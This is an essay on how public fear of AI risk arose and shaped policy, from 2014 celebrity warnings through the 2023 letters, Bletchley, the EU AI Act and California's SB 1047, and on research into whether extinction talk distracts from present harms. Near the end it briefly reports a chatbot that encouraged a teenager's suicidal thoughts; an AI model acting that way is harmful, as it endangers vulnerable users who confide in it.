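Fear of AI began to spread on Twitter before the site started ranking posts in its feed. In *The role of experts in the public perception of risk*, Neri and Cozman (2020) applied the social amplification framework to Twitter data from 2007 to 2018 and concluded that people began to associate AI with risk at the end of 2014. The perceived risk was mostly existential, meaning that AI might wipe out humanity. Neri and Cozman attributed this perception to public statements by prominent experts, since no disaster had occurred that could explain it.

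### The warnings of 2014

In May 2014 the physicist Stephen Hawking, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and colleagues used the film *Transcendence*, in which a scientist's mind is uploaded to a computer, to introduce a newspaper article on whether people were taking AI seriously enough. That summer the entrepreneur Elon Musk recommended the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and tweeted that AI was "potentially more dangerous than nukes" (quoted in Shermer, *Apocalypse A.I*). On 2 December Hawking said that full AI could end the human race. The BBC's *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind* reports that he was also talking about the new system he would use to write and speak. Four days later Ingham and Mollard's *Artificial intelligence* (2014) opened its report on the debate with two film villains, HAL 9000 and the Terminator, so readers met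 them together with the warning.

Dates can't show how the idea spread from Hawking to ordinary users. Neri and Cozman acknowledge that tracing its spread would take a network analysis, which they left to later research. AI was also improving quickly and attracting investment at the time, so some people may have begun to worry without hearing from anyone famous.

Newspaper coverage changed more slowly. Fast and Horvitz (2016), in *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, paid online workers to label more than 8,000 paragraphs that the *New York Times* had published since 1986. The share of AI articles that mentioned fear of losing control of AI more than tripled between the 1980s and the 2010s. But such mentions were rare, with 231 in thirty years, even though the researchers counted a paragraph if only one of three workers saw the fear in it. Optimistic articles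 outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one throughout. The *Times* had also reported on computer scientists' worries about loss of control in 2009, after a meeting that Horvitz helped to organise, so the celebrities of 2014 publicised an existing concern.

Some of the people who issued these warnings were distinguished in other fields but had questionable knowledge of AI, according to Galanos (2019) in *Exploring expanding expertise*. He traces their statements into government documents in the EU, Britain and the United States, and finds that AI specialists were largely absent from these debates. Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the May article and a standard AI textbook, is an exception. Even the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, was uneasy about who got the attention. In *What AI researchers say about risks from AI*, published on the institute's website,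 Krakovna (2015) complained that the media focused "relentlessly" on Musk, Hawking and Bill Gates, and directed readers to a list of AI researchers who had voiced similar concerns.

An October 2016 White House report discussed superintelligent AI but concluded that such long-term concerns should have little effect on current policy. The objection that people warning about AI lacked expertise in it lost most of its force in 2023, when Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who had shared computing's highest award for their work on neural networks, began giving the same warning.

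### Privacy, bias and jobs in 4.3 million posts

A much larger study of social media seems to contradict Neri and Cozman. Li and Li (2024), in *Types and evolution of public risk perception of Artificial Intelligence*, used keywords to collect 4.3 million posts from Twitter, Reddit and similar sites. *Decoding Global AI Risk Perception Evolution*, an English preprint that appears to describe the same data, dates the posts from 2010 to 2023. It reports three dominant risks, which do not include extinction: biased algorithms in decision systems, privacy violations, and labour market disruption.

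Li and Li sorted the posts into six categories: transparency, control of innovation, ethics, decision support, jobs and privacy. None was extinction, so the study could hardly have identified it as a separate concern. A post predicting that AI would kill everyone might have counted as a worry about ethics or control, or matched no category. An automated filter for extremely violent or harmful text might also have removed it before the sorting. Li and Li don't report how many posts the filter removed.

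Suppose that out of 1,000 posts about the dangers of AI, 300 are about extinction, 250 about privacy, 250 about biased decisions and 200 about jobs. A researcher looking for the most common danger will find that it is extinction. If a classifier has no category for extinction and discards the posts it can't place, privacy and biased decisions will each account for 36% of the remaining posts and jobs for 29%. Both results are accurate, but they answer different questions, because the second covers only the posts that fit the classifier's categories.

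Li and Li's main comparison also uses "dominant" in an unusual sense. It counts countries instead of posts, so the Pacific island state of Kiribati counts as much as the United States. Privacy was the leading worry in 33.5% of countries and decision support in 24.2%. The figures for some countries are doubtful. China blocks Twitter and Reddit, and Li and Li excluded posts sent through virtual private networks, the usual way around the block, so the people left in the Chinese sample can't be typical of China.

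Part of the disagreement may reflect a real change. In Li and Li's data, ethical worries led from 2012 to 2016, which they attribute partly to science fiction. Concerns about decision support became more prominent later, as people worried about political manipulation and faked videos around the 2020 US election. Neri and Cozman's data end in 2018. Existential risk may well have first made AI seem dangerous to many Twitter users, and practical complaints may have multiplied once more people had used the technology or been judged by it. Neither study can show what the public as a whole feared, because most people don't post about AI.

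### News and comments in South Korea

Kim and Jung (2025), in *How Generative AI Went From Innovation to Risk*, compared how South Korean journalists and their readers discussed generative AI, which produces text or images. They collected 56,468 articles that mentioned it from the country's largest news portal between January 2023 and June 2024. They also collected up to ten of the most-liked comments under each article, for a total of 68,393 comments.

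Their software grouped the texts into topics and turned each topic into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It did the same with definitions of 22 risks from earlier research, then calculated how similar each topic was to each risk:

similarity = A · B / (‖A‖ × ‖B‖)

A and B are the two vectors. A score near 1 means the texts are about much the same thing, and a score near 0 means they are unrelated. The table ranks the five highest-scoring risks in the articles and in the comments, beside the five that the Korean government's guidelines on generative AI emphasised most. A dash means the risk was outside the top five.

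| Risk | Government guidelines | News articles | Comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | – | 1st (0.576) | – |
| Misuse | – | 2nd (0.558) | 1st (0.507) |
| Industry disruption | – | 3rd (0.518) | 2nd (0.506) |
| Governance | – | 4th (0.510) | 3rd (0.492) |
| Job losses | – | – | 4th (0.483) |
| False output ("hallucination") | 2nd | 5th (0.508) | – |
| Leaks of confidential data | 1st | – | 5th (0.482) |
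| Privacy | 3rd | – | – |
| Intellectual property | 4th | – | – |
| Bias | 5th | – | – |

Kim and Jung conclude that the media amplified the risks of cybersecurity and industry disruption, while commenters amplified job losses and misuse such as cheating and plagiarism. Commenters gave cybersecurity less weight than journalists did, so readers did not simply adopt journalists' priorities. Privacy, bias and intellectual property were not among either group's top five concerns, which suggests that both groups gave them less weight than the government's guidelines did.

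However, the scores are a weak measure of amplification. An article arguing that people exaggerate the danger of cyberattacks could score as high as one that spreads alarm about them. Kim and Jung also treat scores below 0.5 as not meaningful, and the commenters' scores for job losses and leaks are just below that. Most of the text was not about risk. The largest topic in the news was business, and the largest in the comments was short selling, or betting that a share price will fall. Extinction was again missing from the list of risks, although "governance" included problems with human control of AI. The study grouped one comment comparing ChatGPT to *The Terminator* with a topic about cryptocurrency losses. South Korea passed a general AI law in December 2024, but the study can't show whether either group's worries influenced it.

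### The letters of 2023

OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024), in *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, compared AI coverage on 18 of the most visited English-language news sites in the six months before and after the release. The number of AI articles they collected rose from 132 a month to 842. Two people also read 400 sentences that mentioned some kind of danger. They judged AI to be the source of the danger in about a third of the sentences published before the release and about two thirds of those published after it. Fraud and other specific abuses accounted for much of the increase, but vague references to "AI risks" also roughly doubled.

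Political and business leaders became more prominent in the coverage too, and language about warnings became three times as common. ChatGPT was only part of the cause, because the decade's best-known expert warnings also came in the second six months.

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause, for at least six months, the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. *Are the robots taking over?* (Hilliard, Kazim and Ledain, 2024) reports that the letter eventually attracted almost 34,000 signatures. It calls the reaction to AI "mass hysteria", but a petition of that size is weak evidence for that claim. Two of the paper's three authors work for a company that sells services for managing AI risk.

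The Pew Research Center found that the share of Americans who were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 38% in December 2022 to 52% the following summer. But the push for the letter came from the institute, not the public. *Why They're Worried* (2023) recounts that the institute personally approached researchers and people in industry, and had hundreds of their signatures weeks before publication. Those signatures gave the letter its credibility, although it was unclear how many signatories agreed with all of it. No laboratory paused, and Musk, who had signed, announced his own AI company in July.

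On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton, Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it. The statement was short enough that people who disagreed about pauses, timelines and laws could all sign.

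This statement most clearly reached a head of government. In September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated its warning in a speech to the European Parliament (Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, *AI going rogue?*, 2026). She cited the experts rather than public alarm. Critics objected to the signatories' influence. The computer scientist Joanna Bryson called the statement "openly regulatory interference" (quoted in *Measuring the Machine*, 2026), and many AI ethics researchers objected that such warnings distract from present AI harms. The statement had less effect on the public. Trippenbach and colleagues concluded in 2025 that campaigns centred on existential risk had not produced sustained mobilisation.

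### Hinton's departure and the Senate hearing

Between the two letters, on 1 May 2023, the *New York Times* reported that Hinton had left Google to speak freely about the dangers of AI. Resigning for that reason is a strong signal of concern, although Hinton did not accuse Google of hiding anything and said it had acted responsibly. The story that the "godfather of AI" had quit was also easy to repeat.

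Few people controlled the supply of such stories. Cade Metz, who reported Hinton's departure, had written more than 200 of the 3,098 AI articles in one sample of British and American coverage, according to research that Ryazanov and colleagues cite. No law can be traced to the departure, but it freed Hinton to advocate publicly, and he later supported California's safety bill. In October 2024 he shared the Nobel Prize in Physics, which made him harder to dismiss.

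Two weeks after Hinton's announcement, a Senate judiciary subcommittee questioned Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. The subcommittee's chairman, Richard Blumenthal, began by playing an AI imitation of his own voice reading remarks that ChatGPT had written. Altman told the senators that if the technology went wrong, it could go "quite wrong", and proposed a federal agency to license the most capable models.

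Public concern helps explain why senators wanted the hearing. Several of them said Congress had acted too late on social media and should not repeat the mistake. They asked more about elections, jobs and children, subjects they could expect to hear about from voters, than about extinction. However, the proposal for a licensing agency came from Altman, the head of a company the agency would regulate, who had dined with about 60 members of the House the evening before. He may have been sincere, but licences can protect established firms from smaller competitors, and he was unusually well placed to shape lawmakers' ideas of a solution.

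In September 2023, Blumenthal and the Republican Josh Hawley published a framework that included licensing. It put catastrophic AI risk on the agenda but never became law. By May 2025, Altman was telling another Senate committee that requiring government approval before companies released powerful models would be "disastrous".

President Biden acted without Congress in October 2023, signing an executive order that, among many other things, required companies to tell the government about safety tests on models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. His deputy chief of staff, Bruce Reed, told the Associated Press that Biden had watched a *Mission: Impossible* film at Camp David in which the villain was a rogue AI, and that it had given him more to worry about. This is weak evidence that the film influenced the order, just as Reagan's viewing of *The Day After* is weak evidence that it influenced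 his policy. Biden had been meeting scientists and company heads for months, and Reed himself said that the president was already concerned. Donald Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025.

### Bletchley

In November 2023 the British government brought ministers, scientists and company heads to Bletchley Park for a summit on AI safety. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, could cause serious and even catastrophic harm. Several companies agreed to let governments test new models before release, and Britain set up an AI Safety Institute to run the tests.

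The summit owed much more to elite persuasion than to public fear. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in May 2023 and announced the summit two weeks later. To lead the team that became the institute, he chose Ian Hogarth, an investor who had published an essay that April calling for a slower race to "God-like AI". AI was not an election issue in Britain at the time. In a speech a week before the summit, Sunak mentioned the risk of extinction but told the public not to lose sleep over it. There is little sign that the public was panicking, although a politician trying to calm a panic might have said the same.

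Public concern made the summit politically safe, since few voters would object to testing dangerous software. The summit also placed little burden on companies, because the declaration created no legal duties and the testing was voluntary. The international agreement weakened quickly. At the next full summit, in Paris in February 2025, the emphasis moved to investment and opportunity, and Britain and the United States refused to sign that summit's declaration. The institute was more durable and survived a change of government, though ministers renamed it the AI Security Institute in the same month as the Paris summit.

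### General-purpose models in the EU AI Act

The European Union was writing its AI Act before any of these warnings, so a public scare can't have started that work. The Commission's draft of April 2021 regulated particular uses, such as software that screens job applicants, and had no separate rules for models that could do many things. From 2021, the Future of Life Institute lobbied for the Act to cover such general-purpose systems, and national governments added a provision on them in December 2022, days after ChatGPT appeared.

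The pause letter probably made the EU's AI Act stricter. In April 2023, twelve members of the European Parliament working on the act answered it with their own letter, which said they shared some of its concerns, promised rules for very powerful AI and asked for a world summit. That June, Parliament added duties for the makers of such models. ChatGPT's popularity gave Parliament another reason to add them, because an AI law that did not cover the most famous AI product would have looked absurd.

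Research on Sweden also suggests that elites led the debate, though not mainly politicians. In *Setting the AI Agenda*, Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2024) examined 74 opinion articles about AI in Swedish newspapers up to October 2023. Academics wrote 31, people from companies 15 and politicians 14. From 2022 onwards, the articles put more emphasis on short-term risks, even as the risk of extinction was making headlines elsewhere. Opinion editors prefer authors with credentials, so the count is better evidence of who got published than of who persuaded readers.

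Elites also nearly removed the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. In November 2023, after lobbying by European AI companies such as Mistral, France, Germany and Italy argued that developers of these models should regulate themselves. The compromise reached in December 2023 kept binding duties. Every developer must publish a summary of its training data. A model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations is presumed to pose "systemic risk", and its developer must also test it, reduce serious risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents.

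A threshold based on computing power fits catastrophic AI risk better than the original list of uses did, because a dangerous ability could appear in a model with no particular purpose. The threshold is still crude, since developers keep getting more ability from the same amount of computing. The rules took effect in August 2025, and their details are in a voluntary code of practice. The Commission made Bengio, a scientist who had warned of extinction, one of the chairs of the groups that drafted the code, which gave him a role in deciding what the law would mean in practice.

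### California's SB 1047

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. It advanced further than any earlier American bill so closely focused on catastrophic AI risk. The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10²⁶ calculations. Developers would have had to write a safety plan, hire outside auditors and be able to shut a model down. The state could have sued them over failures that caused or threatened mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage.

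Specialists helped write the bill. Bareis and colleagues, who call it alarmist, note that the Center for AI Safety, which had published the extinction statement, helped to draft it. They also cite critics who say that the bill pulled American policy towards speculative threats. But the bill regulated what companies do before releasing a model, and testing whether a model can help with biological weapons would be useful even if one does not expect an AI takeover.

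Public support is harder to judge because poll results varied with who commissioned them. Polls for the AI Policy Institute, which favours regulation, found that clear majorities of Californians supported the bill. A poll for the state's Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill, described it differently and found that less than a third supported it. Most respondents had probably never heard of SB 1047 before the pollster explained it. This is typical of issues that concern many people but get little of their attention, and it left legislators fairly free to follow the advocates they trusted. The state senate passed the bill by 32 votes to 1 in May, before most of the opposition had organised.

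Both sides then recruited well-known allies. OpenAI, Google, Meta and several Democrats in Congress, including Nancy Pelosi, opposed the bill, while Hinton, Bengio and Musk supported it. Wiener weakened it in August, partly at Anthropic's request, and the legislature passed it at the end of the month. In September more than 100 people from film and television, including J. J. Abrams and Jane Fonda, urged Governor Gavin Newsom to sign it. The entertainment industry, whose jobs AI had recently threatened, had itself begun to amplify fear of the technology.

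Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He argued that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller models might be just as dangerous, and that the bill didn't account for whether a system was used in a high-risk setting. These are real objections to how well the bill matched the risk, though they would also have suited companies worried about liability. AI companies matter a great deal to California's economy, and few voters were likely to punish him for a veto. The legislature did not try to override it. Newsom asked a group of experts to propose alternatives, and a year later he signed a narrower bill by Wiener. It requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, but does not require them to hire auditors.

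## Whether talk of catastrophe draws attention away from present AI harms: the tests, 2023–2025

Many critics of the 2023 letters objected that warnings about extinction would take attention away from people AI was already harming. If they were right, fear of catastrophe could make regulation of other AI harms less likely. Surveys since then suggest that individuals can worry about both, but newsrooms and legislatures are less able to address both at once.

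### The distraction argument

In June 2023 Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging service Signal, called talk of extinction a "ghost story" that was hijacking the debate about what regulation should solve. The same month an editorial in *Nature* told readers to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) quotes the editorial and disputes it. The sociologist Alex Hanna and the linguist Emily Bender argued in *Scientific American* that AI policy should rest on sound research, and that too little of this research came from people independent of the industry. Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League to campaign against biased software, said in October that putting hypothetical harms first "shifts the flow of valuable resources and legislative attention".

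The argument that talk of catastrophe draws attention away from present harms is strongest when it doesn't assume that the risk of extinction is zero. Legislators have limited time for hearings, and a threat to everyone alive will seem more important than a biased hiring program, even if the threat is very unlikely. The best-known witnesses on extinction build AI models or used to, so a hearing on extinction gives the industry more influence, while nobody invites the applicant whom the software wrongly rejected. Rules for future systems also cost companies little today. Meanwhile, the present harms continue, often to people whom politicians can ignore at little political risk.

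Some versions of the distraction argument also attribute a motive to AI companies. According to *Views on AI aren't binary* (2023), a company that warns about its own technology advertises how powerful it is and gains influence over regulators. It can also call for rules on hypothetical systems while avoiding questions about copyright and surveillance. But companies can benefit from the distraction argument too. In November 2023 Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, warned against letting speculative predictions crowd out "proximate challenges", and in 2024 Meta opposed California's bill on catastrophic risk. Motives on either side are weak evidence of whether talk of catastrophe draws attention away from present harms.

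*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) questions each causal step in the distraction argument. The success of ChatGPT, for example, is a simpler explanation for the boom in AI investment than the talk of extinction that critics blame, and it isn't obvious that investment takes effort away from present harms. The paper accepts that some distraction is possible when a warning is very abstract, concerns only systems that don't exist yet and explicitly plays down current problems.

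"Distraction" can mean that individuals worry less about present harms, that the media cover them less, or that legislators act on them less. Each could be true without the others, and researchers have tested the effect on individuals best.

### Three experiments with headlines

For *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, the political scientists Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran three online experiments with 10,800 people, none of whom took part twice. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

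Each experiment randomly assigned people to four groups. One group read five headlines and their opening lines about AI as a threat to humanity. Another read five about present harms such as bias and misinformation, and a third read five about AI's benefits. The control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in tone would not affect the results.

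Participants then rated statements about catastrophic risks, present harms and benefits. They judged whether AI could cause each outcome, how likely the outcome was within ten years and how significant its impact would be. The table shows how the ratings of people who had read the catastrophe headlines differed from those of the control group. By the usual standard, a difference is unlikely to be due to chance if its P value, adjusted for the number of hypotheses tested, is below 0.05.

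| What people rated | Experiment | Scale | Difference | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risk: capability | February | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.005 |
| Catastrophic risk: capability | June | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| Catastrophic risk: capability | June | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| Present harms: capability | February | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.005 |
| Present harms: capability | June | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
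| Present harms: capability | June | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Present harms: likelihood | May | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Present harms: likelihood | June | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Present harms: impact | May | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Present harms: impact | June | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The catastrophe headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, at least on the five-point scale. Six of the seven results for present harms were increases in concern, including the only clear one, from February. People in every group also rated present harms as more likely than catastrophe, and rated AI as more capable of causing them.

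The exception is the May result for impact, which narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance. That alone is not a good reason to dismiss it, since a p-value of 0.051 is practically the same as one of 0.049. A better reason for doubt is that the result did not reappear in June, in a larger experiment where participants rated every statement instead of one chosen at random from each category. The June figures are compatible with a fall of at most about 0.2 points on the ten-point scale. Averaging the two experiments gives a fall of about 0.15 points, which is too small to distinguish from zero.

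Hoes and Gilardi therefore have good evidence that a few frightening headlines don't make people much less concerned about present harms. But the rating scales measured concern, while the distraction argument is largely about how much attention those harms get. The headlines could also have made people more worried about AI in general while making present harms seem relatively less important. If these two effects were about equal, they would cancel out in the comparison with people who had read nothing.

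Participants saw the headlines once and answered straight away. People who use X or TikTok may see such messages every day for years, and those messages may replace others they would have seen, whereas the experiment removed nothing from anyone's feed. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes drew the suitably modest conclusion that discussion of long-term risks was "not automatically" at the expense of alertness to present ones.

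### The finite pool of worry

Psychologists had a reason to expect distraction. According to the "finite pool of worry" hypothesis, which the psychologist Elke Weber developed in the 1990s to explain changing concern about the environment, people can only worry so much, so a new fear reduces older ones. The 2008 recession seemed to confirm this, since concern about climate change fell while people worried about money. The Covid-19 pandemic was a much harder test, because a frightening new threat reached almost everywhere within weeks.

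*Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19* (Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues, 2021) surveyed the same 1,858 British residents in April 2019 and June 2020. On three of four measures, people considered climate change as serious as before. On the fourth, their rating of its seriousness for "you and your family" fell by 0.10 on a five-point scale. After three months of lockdown, 55% called climate change the bigger threat to the world's future and 33% chose Covid-19. But the share of British tweets containing "climate" fell from 0.145% to 0.064%.

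Sisco, Constantino and colleagues (2023) found much the same in other countries. In *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry*, they followed worry and attention in the United States, Italy and China. As the pandemic grew, people paid less attention to climate change but did not become less worried about it. The researchers concluded that people may have a finite pool of attention, but found little evidence for a finite pool of worry.

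Facebook data show how large the loss of attention could be. Spisak, State and colleagues (2022), in *Large-scale decrease in the social salience of climate change*, analysed every link American users shared between August 2019 and December 2020. On a typical day before late March 2020, 0.25% of links were about climate change. Over the next four and a half months, only 0.05% were, a drop of 80%. The absolute number of climate links also fell, so pandemic news was not simply diluting their share. Sharing of climate links recovered briefly that autumn, when wildfires and drought hit the western states.

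Spisak and colleagues suspect that surveys overstate concern about the climate, because people may claim to care when that seems the respectable answer. The same bias could affect the AI experiments, since few participants would want to seem indifferent to discrimination. However, people can stop sharing articles about a danger and still fear it. For example, parents whose children were suddenly at home all day had less time for Facebook posts about the climate.

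Lost attention could still reduce worry in the long run. CU Boulder's *waning attention climate change amid pandemic could have lasting effects* (2020) describes experiments in which directing people's attention to an environmental risk, even momentarily, made it seem more frightening and more worth reducing than risks they weren't thinking about. Britons' concern about climate change may have lasted through a few months of reduced attention because they had known about it for decades. Many people have only recently heard of AI companions or voice-cloning fraud, so concern about them might fade sooner.

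The pandemic is also an imperfect comparison because Covid-19 and climate change are separate problems, while both kinds of AI risk come from the same technology. This difference favours those who doubt that talk of catastrophe distracts from present harms. *A Finite Pool of Worry or a Finite Pool of Attention?* (2020), an early presentation of the pandemic research by Sisco, Constantino and colleagues, covered 17.6 million tweets and 82,000 news articles. Climate change and terrorism got less attention on days when Covid-19 got more, but the economy and unemployment got more too, because the pandemic was also destroying jobs. Similarly, an article about superintelligence can easily mention unemployment or deepfakes.

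### Limited space in newscasts and committees

The amount of attention available is closer to fixed in the media than among the public. Zhu (1992), in *Issue Competition and Attention Distraction*, pointed out that an American network newscast had about 22 minutes for 12 to 15 stories, and that the front page of the *New York Times* usually had seven or eight. A new story had to push out an old one. He argued that the public agenda was also zero-sum, with one issue rising at the expense of others. Even when surveys let people name as many important problems as they liked, people named at most four or five on average.

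Zhu expressed the competition as an equation. With only two issues, it is:

change in P = b × M × Q − c × N × P

P is the percentage of people who consider the first issue the most important, and M is the number of recent news stories about it. Q and N are the same figures for the rival issue. The first term represents people who switch from the rival issue to the first because of news coverage, and the second represents those who switch the other way because of the rival's coverage. The constants b and c measure how persuasive the coverage is.

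Suppose 4% of people name present AI harms as the top problem and 2% name extinction. In one week the news carries five stories about present harms and 20 about extinction, and both constants are 0.01. Present harms gain 0.01 × 5 × 2 = 0.1 percentage points and lose 0.01 × 20 × 4 = 0.8 percentage points, so their share falls from 4% to 3.3%. If stories about extinction instead remind people of present harms, c, the constant used to calculate the loss, becomes negative. With c at −0.005, the same week's news raises the share from 4% to 4.5%.

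Zhu found both patterns by comparing polls with front pages and evening newscasts over 48 weeks in 1990 and 1991, when the leading issues were the federal deficit, the Gulf War and the recession. Coverage of the war drew public attention away from the deficit after Iraq invaded Kuwait, and coverage of the deficit drew it back when the government shut down that October. But news about the deficit or the war increased concern about the recession, probably because reporters speculated about the damage to the economy. Zhu also cited research on AIDS, cancer and sexually transmitted diseases, where coverage of one either had no effect on concern about the others or increased it.

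Present AI harms could well be like the recession and gain attention from coverage of almost anything to do with AI. The evidence for this is only an analogy, and Zhu's test had weaknesses that he mostly acknowledged. The three issues accounted for only about 40% of poll answers, but Zhu assumed that they competed only with each other. Applied to AI, that assumption would mean that any concern extinction gained had to come from present harms. But people who begin to worry about extinction may previously have put immigration or inflation first, in which case present harms would lose nothing. *Competition, Cooperation, and Coexistence* (Peng and Zhu, 2022) found that issues in Gallup polls from 1958 to 2020 mainly competed, although some pairs rose together.

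Scarce attention matters most in legislatures when members have to decide something. Jones and Baumgartner (2005) explain in *The Politics of Attention* that a government can handle many problems at once by leaving them to specialised committees and agencies. When a problem reaches the top of government, it nearly always takes up agenda space and can push others aside without anyone intending it. A warning that would lead to action in a quiet year may therefore be ignored in a busy one. Lewallen (2024), in *The influence of conflict on agenda setting in the US Congress*, calls the move from many issues to one a "serial shift" and adds that giving priority to an issue also gives priority to its advocates. This supports the critics' complaint about who gets to testify.

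Distraction is therefore more likely at some stages of lawmaking than at others. In committee, one group of senators can study deepfakes while another studies biological weapons. The subjects compete much more directly when party leaders have floor time for only one AI bill before a recess, or when a minister can fund only one AI institute. But if warnings of catastrophe are the reason for the floor time or the institute, present harms may get a share of time or money that would not otherwise have been available.

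### Coverage, searches, grants and policy

The risk of extinction from AI received far more publicity in the spring of 2023 than before, which makes that period a rough test. If attention to AI risks were zero-sum, present harms should have received less of it, but in the news they don't appear to have. On the 18 news sites described earlier, fraud and other specific abuses accounted for much of the rise in sentences that blamed AI for a danger.

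Google searches about present AI harms also mostly rose. Between the months after ChatGPT's release and the months after the extinction warnings, search interest in algorithmic bias rose by 0.5 standard deviations, in AI ethics by 1.0 and in copyright by 1.3, while interest in autonomous weapons fell by 0.5. Critics of the warnings, including Whittaker and Bender, gained Twitter followers at least as fast as before.

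These increases could just reflect the popularity of AI. A regression partly corrects for this by holding general interest in AI constant. In search data from January 2022 onwards, a rise of one standard deviation in searches about existential risk went with a fall of 0.3 in searches about copyright and a rise of 0.3 in searches for the Algorithmic Justice League. Most of the other effects were too small to distinguish from zero. The copyright result fits the claim that companies benefit when attention shifts to existential risk, but the method assumes that nothing else affected both kinds of search. A lawsuit by authors or the release of a new model would violate that assumption.

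Organisations working on present harms did not lose their funding either. The Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years in 2021 and $1.33 million over three years in August 2023, nearly four times as much per year. Its grants to the Distributed AI Research Institute rose from about $330,000 to $550,000 a year. In November 2023, ten American foundations announced more than $200 million for similar work. Foundations often take months to decide on a grant, so some of this money may reflect priorities from before the warnings. The grants also can't show whether these groups would have received more if nobody had talked about extinction.

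The policy results were mixed. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 covered bias, fraud, privacy and job displacement as well as tests of powerful models. Buolamwini, who had feared that attention would shift away from present harms, called it "quite comprehensive". Between June and November, members of Congress from both parties also introduced bills on privacy, workers' rights, election interference and deepfakes, though introducing a bill takes little time and commits nobody to passing it.

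The Bletchley summit fits the distraction argument better. Three of its four round tables on risk covered subjects related to catastrophe, and the fourth covered democracy, human rights and fairness together. The organisers said other international bodies and national governments were already dealing with present harms. That division of work is reasonable if those bodies and governments are effective, and a summit is a natural place to discuss risks that cross borders. When Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute in February 2025, ministers said it would no longer focus on bias or freedom of speech. The institute still gained a team for criminal misuse, including fraud and images of child sexual abuse, so it moved towards security and away from fairness in particular. Political pressure from Washington may explain this shift better than fear of extinction.

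Together, these records make a sudden loss of attention to present harms in 2023 very unlikely. They can't rule out a slower or smaller loss, because nobody can observe 2023 without the warnings. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) treats the headline experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals, but leaves open whether the warnings divert funding, expertise or regulators' attention. It cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can create a "visibility gap" around documented harms.

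### Whether present harms crowd out catastrophe

The opposite complaint has received less research. Some people who worry about extinction say that politicians hear "AI safety", think of biased chatbots or censorship, and stop listening. The main results from Hoes and Gilardi don't address this complaint, because they concern how catastrophe headlines affect worry about present harms, and the reverse effect could differ.

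The best evidence that present harms motivate people more than catastrophe when the two compete is the message test by Trippenbach and colleagues. In October 2025 they tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans. Each person answered 15 questions, each showing four random messages, and picked the message most likely to make them act, for instance by signing a petition, and the one least likely to. Having to choose kept people from calling every message important, as they can on ordinary rating scales.

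Jobs and children ranked highest, weapons of mass destruction third, and existential risk last. The paper's summary says existential risk ranked last in every demographic group, but in the detailed results it ranked fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24. Young people may take existential risk more seriously, or they may care less about messages aimed at parents.

Three messages are a small sample of what could be said about a theme. One message about an AI therapist did so badly that it considerably lowered the score for mental health, which would otherwise have been about average. Better messages about extinction might also have scored higher. Because the method forces a choice, a gain for one theme is always a loss for another, and the test can't show whether hearing about jobs makes anybody less worried about extinction.

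Trippenbach and colleagues, who openly want to mobilise the public, propose talking about jobs and children to create demand for rules that would also reduce the larger risks. They therefore have a reason to prefer messages that work, but no obvious reason to want messages about extinction to do badly, since they worry about extinction themselves. Their focus groups suggest a difficulty with jobs, the winning theme. People cared a great deal about jobs but rarely connected the danger to politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

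Search data support the view that specific tragedies draw more attention than warnings. Searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low after the 2023 letters and the Bletchley summit. Searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until late August 2025, when the press reported on the suicide of Adam Raine, a teenager who had confided in ChatGPT. The timing suggests that a present harm made people curious about regulation in general, though those who searched after reading about Raine's death probably wanted rules on chatbots and children.

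Attention to present harms could crowd out attention to catastrophe most easily after a law on present harms passes. A legislator who has voted to protect children from chatbots can tell voters that she has dealt with AI, and her colleagues may turn to another subject. The state laws passed since 2024 deal mostly with present harms, but they would do so even without crowding out, because present harms have identifiable victims and laws against them are easier to agree on.

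### Shared fears and separate rules

Attention to one kind of AI risk may also help with the other. *Big Bang, Low Bar* suggests that people can care about both, and recommends a joint approach that looks for connections between them. One connection is distrust: a voter who has seen a company release a chatbot that encouraged a teenager's suicidal thoughts has reason to doubt that the company will test more dangerous models carefully. Conversely, a warning that companies don't fully understand their systems is also a good reason to keep those systems away from decisions about bail or welfare.

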